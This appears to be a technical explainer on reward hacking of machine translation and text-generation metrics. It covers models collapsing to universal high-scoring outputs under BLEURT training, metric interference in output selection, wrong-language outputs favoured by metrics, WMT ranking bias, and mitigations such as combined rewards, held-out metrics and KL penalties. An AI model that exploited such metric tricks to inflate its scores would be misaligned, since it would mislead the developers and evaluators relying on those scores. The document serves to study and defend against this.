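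People rated Liu and colleagues' final model higher than a competing system, Tag&Gen, for both style and content, even though Tag&Gen had the higher style accuracy on Amazon, at 79.9%. For style, they gave the final model 2.09 out of 3 and Tag&Gen 1.98. Liu and colleagues had found other reward weights that gave better automatic scores, but decided against them partly based on reading the outputs.

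### One translation for every input

In both of those cases, the outputs still had something to do with their sources. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, describe a translation system that lost even that. They first trained it on human translations, then continued with an automatic metric. For each source sentence $x$, the system proposed 12 translations, and training minimised the expected loss

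$$\sum_{\hat{y}} P(\hat{y} \mid x)\,\Delta(\hat{y}, y)$$

where $\Delta$ is large when the metric scores the proposal $\hat{y}$ badly against the reference $y$. The sum falls when probability moves from low-scoring proposals to high-scoring ones.

The researchers tried this with six metrics. One was BLEURT, a neural metric that had done well on the outputs of existing systems in Pauli and colleagues' comparison. For English-to-German translation, training on BLEURT raised the system's BLEURT score by 15% and reduced its BLEU score to zero.

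The system had mostly stopped translating. Its most common output, a clumsy German text about a hotel in a good location with helpful staff, appeared for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. The second most common appeared 386 times and differed from it by one capital letter. The hotel text scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was *123* and 0.83 when it was *May the sunshine always be with you*. Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations because they score well whatever the reference is.

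The fixed sentence in style transfer scores poorly on content preservation, but here the content metric itself gave a fixed text a high score. Yan and colleagues traced the text's subject to the training data, which contained many hotel reviews, so the system could easily write about hotels. They suspect that related data also influenced BLEURT.

Training a system on BARTScore, a metric based on a language model's probabilities, led to a different universal translation. Many of the German-to-English outputs were *Mallorca!* repeated over and over. Yan and colleagues suggest that such a metric favours text that is easy to generate, much as perplexity does.

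The damage depended on the metric and the languages. For translation into English, training on BLEURT also raised scores on other neural metrics. For English to German, training on COMET, another neural metric, raised the COMET score by 13% and lowered BLEU by 15%, but the output didn't collapse. This doesn't prove that COMET is safe, because comparing the metrics wouldn't reveal a flaw they all share.

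### Selecting outputs with the metric that grades them

A system can also exploit a metric without further training, by generating several candidates and keeping the one that scores highest. Choosing among 20 candidates makes any particular output at most 20 times as likely, so selection still inflates the score but is less likely than training to find very rare tricks.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference. They used minimum Bayes risk decoding, generating 20 Chinese translations of each English source and keeping the one with the highest average similarity to the others, as measured by a metric. The table compares this method with ordinary decoding, where the model writes one translation by always taking the most probable next token. Lower MetricX scores are better.

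| Metric used for selection | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Each metric gave the highest scores to translations selected with it. In an ordinary comparison, a COMET gain of more than one point would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues think that figure is too high here. The fall in chrF and BLEU doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because these overlap scores penalise wording that differs from the reference. Earlier studies found that people do prefer translations selected with neural metrics. The metric can still exaggerate a real gain, and a comparison of COMET with human scores on another test set showed this kind of distortion.

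Using a metric to choose training data had milder effects. When Pombal and colleagues used one neural metric to pick 80,000 training examples out of 10 million, chrF rose from 24.4 to 26.6 and the other metrics also improved. Each metric still tended to give higher scores to the system trained on the examples it had selected, so the scores couldn't be used to determine which selection was best.

Selecting the output with the best score can also favor text in the wrong language. The 2026 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tested ten language pairs without human references, and *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) built substitute references for these pairs and six others. It used seven models to translate 3,277 documents in up to 26 ways, then selected the version of each that scored best on metrics that need no reference. A language identifier flagged 154 of the selected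 translations as being in the wrong language, though nine of these were false alarms in which it mistook Indonesian for Malay. Of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in fluent Russian, which the metrics had scored above correct Kazakh.

### How WMT limits the bias

WMT's organisers have to rank systems whose developers may have used any of the standard metrics. For most language pairs, the 2025 automatic ranking combined three trained metrics (CometKiwi, MetricX and xCOMET) with two language models acting as judges (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). The judges' prompt names the target language, since trained metrics can give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language.

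To put the scores on one scale, the organisers subtracted the median system's score on each metric and divided by the distance from the 25th percentile to the best system:

$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{Q_{100} - Q_{25}}$$

Leaving the bottom quarter out of the denominator keeps a few terrible systems from squeezing the other systems' scores together. The ranking then used the plain average of the $z$ values.

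The two systems below show how equal weights can fail. The figures are for English to Egyptian Arabic translation. Lower is better for MetricX and for the final rank.

| System | CometKiwi | MetricX | xCOMET | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 5.7 | 0.388 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 7.6 | 0.267 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 5.6 |

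All three trained metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, while both judges ranked Gemini higher. Trained metrics tend to agree with each other, so three of them provide less evidence than three independent measures would, but they made up three-fifths of the average. The judges weren't an independent check either, because some participants had used the same judging method as a training reward.

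*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one of the automatic rankings, but people rated it considerably lower than the top systems. In the human ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro won in 14 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT came 21st of 35 in the remaining automatic ranking, for Bhojpuri, where the organisers didn't trust the neural metrics and used only a version of chrF. It may simply be weaker in Bhojpuri, though.

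In 2025, the automatic ranking also helped decide which systems people would rate. The budget covered human evaluation of only about 18 systems per language pair, so a good system with poor metric scores could be left out.

For the following year, WMT (2026) announced that people would rate every system except obviously broken ones, and that it would publish no preliminary automatic ranking. To keep this affordable, it planned to sample weaker systems less and less as ratings came in.

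The 2026 results contain another example of the bias. When Kanojia and colleagues scored the participating systems with chrF against their machine-made references, GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of those references, came first, although human raters ranked it eighth. The rest of the ranking agreed well with the human raters' ranking. On texts that also had a human translation, scoring against the machine-made references matched the human raters' ranking as closely as scoring against the human translation did (rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.82).

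### Several rewards at once

Training on two metrics stopped the collapse that Yan and colleagues had found. They measured variety by the entropy of the system's outputs over the 3,003 test sentences. If every output is different, the entropy is $\log_2 3003 \approx 11.55$ bits. Training on BLEURT alone gave 6.58 bits, about the same as choosing among 96 sentences. Adding either BERTScore or COMET to the reward brought the entropy back to 11.55. With BLEURT and COMET together, COMET rose by about 14.5% while the word-matching metrics held steady. The hotel text raised BLEURT but lowered the other metric, so it no longer earned a high combined reward.

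The evidence from summarisation is weaker. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) adds two rewards to ROUGE, one for covering the important words and one for logical entailment (whether one text follows from another). Training on the combination beat training on ROUGE alone on all four automatic metrics, but three of those were versions of ROUGE. The system also used the mixed objective, so the extra rewards weren't its only protection against unreadable output.

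Adding rewards doesn't fix a flaw they all share. In Kanojia and colleagues' experiment, selecting with one metric left 162 documents in the wrong language, and one combination of three metrics still left 131. Subtracting a penalty from the score of any candidate that the language identifier rejected brought the number to zero, as did removing those candidates. Both methods worked because the language identifier detected an error that the other metrics missed. The choice between them hardly mattered: with the same metric weights, the average MetricX error was 4.071 for the penalty and 4.067 for removal.

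The choice of formula matters more in training, where a strict one can leave the system with nothing to learn from. Suppose the reward is a rubric of ten yes-or-no criteria for a polite rewrite. A fixed polite sentence that passes six criteria and fails the four about content scores 0.6 if the criteria are averaged and 0 if they are multiplied. But if the untrained system passes each criterion 70% of the time, independently, it passes all ten with a probability of $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%. With multiplication, both outputs in a training loop like the one above would score 0 in 94% of rounds, leaving no difference between them to learn from.

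A compromise is to require only the criteria that the trivial output fails, and average the rest. The system passes all four content criteria 24% of the time, so at least one of the two outputs scores above 0 in 42% of rounds instead of 6%. The fixed sentence still scores 0. None of these formulas prevents a system from gaming the score by copying the source and putting an emotional word in front of it.

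Rubrics can be accurate on ordinary outputs. *Hy-MT3* (2026) describes a rubric-based translation evaluator that ranked fourth when compared with ten human annotators on 651 Chinese–English translations. BLEURT also looked good on ordinary outputs, so a developer who wants to train on a rubric should first do a short training run and read the outputs.

### Metrics held out of training

Developers often select or train with one metric and report another. For example, *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) chooses translations with one metric, grades them with five others, and adds human ratings for English to Japanese.

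A held-out metric guards against gaming only to the extent that it differs from the metric used in training. Pombal and colleagues found that selecting outputs with BLEURT also distorted COMET's scores for individual sentences, though less than selecting them with COMET did. The two metrics were trained on similar data, and their scores have a correlation of 0.75.

The *game* trick also worked on a second classifier, for the same reason. Liu and colleagues trained this one using the language model BERT, and it gave the trick model 70.4%, their repaired model 57.6% and the human rewrites only 51.3%. The bias was in the reviews, so any classifier trained on them could learn it. Counting the new words in the outputs, or having a person read them, would have been a better check.

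Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction called MintAdjust. To correct COMET scores, for example, it learns how COMET usually relates to a range of other metrics on systems that didn't use COMET. For a system that did, it replaces the actual COMET score with one predicted from the other metrics. On the 2024 WMT data, this ranked systems more accurately than the organisers' own combination of metrics. Because the correction relies on the other metrics, it can't remove a bias they share with COMET.

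### Staying close to the starting model

Another fix limits how far training can change the system. The mixed objective of Paulus and colleagues does this indirectly, because word prediction pulls the model back towards human-written text. Yan and colleagues tested the same idea on the system that had collapsed. As they gave word prediction more weight, the damage to the other metrics gradually disappeared. The results were best when BLEURT had 40% or 60% of the weight. At those settings, the word-matching metrics stayed stable and the neural metrics rose.

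Developers of large language models often use a more direct penalty. They subtract from the reward a multiple $\beta$ of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the starting model. If training finds the optimum, the probability of an output $y$ becomes

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is its probability under the starting model and $r$ its reward. Suppose ordinary outputs earn 0.7 and a trick earns 0.9, and the starting model produces the trick once in a million outputs. The table shows how often the trained model would produce it, with a second column for a trick that starts out more common.

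| β | Trick starts at 1 in 1,000,000 | Trick starts at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 18,000 | 36% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | almost 100% |

A weak penalty gives almost no protection. A strong one stops rare tricks from becoming common, but it fails against a trick that the starting model already uses occasionally. Copying the source is often such a trick, so a developer should measure how often the starting model copies before relying on the penalty.
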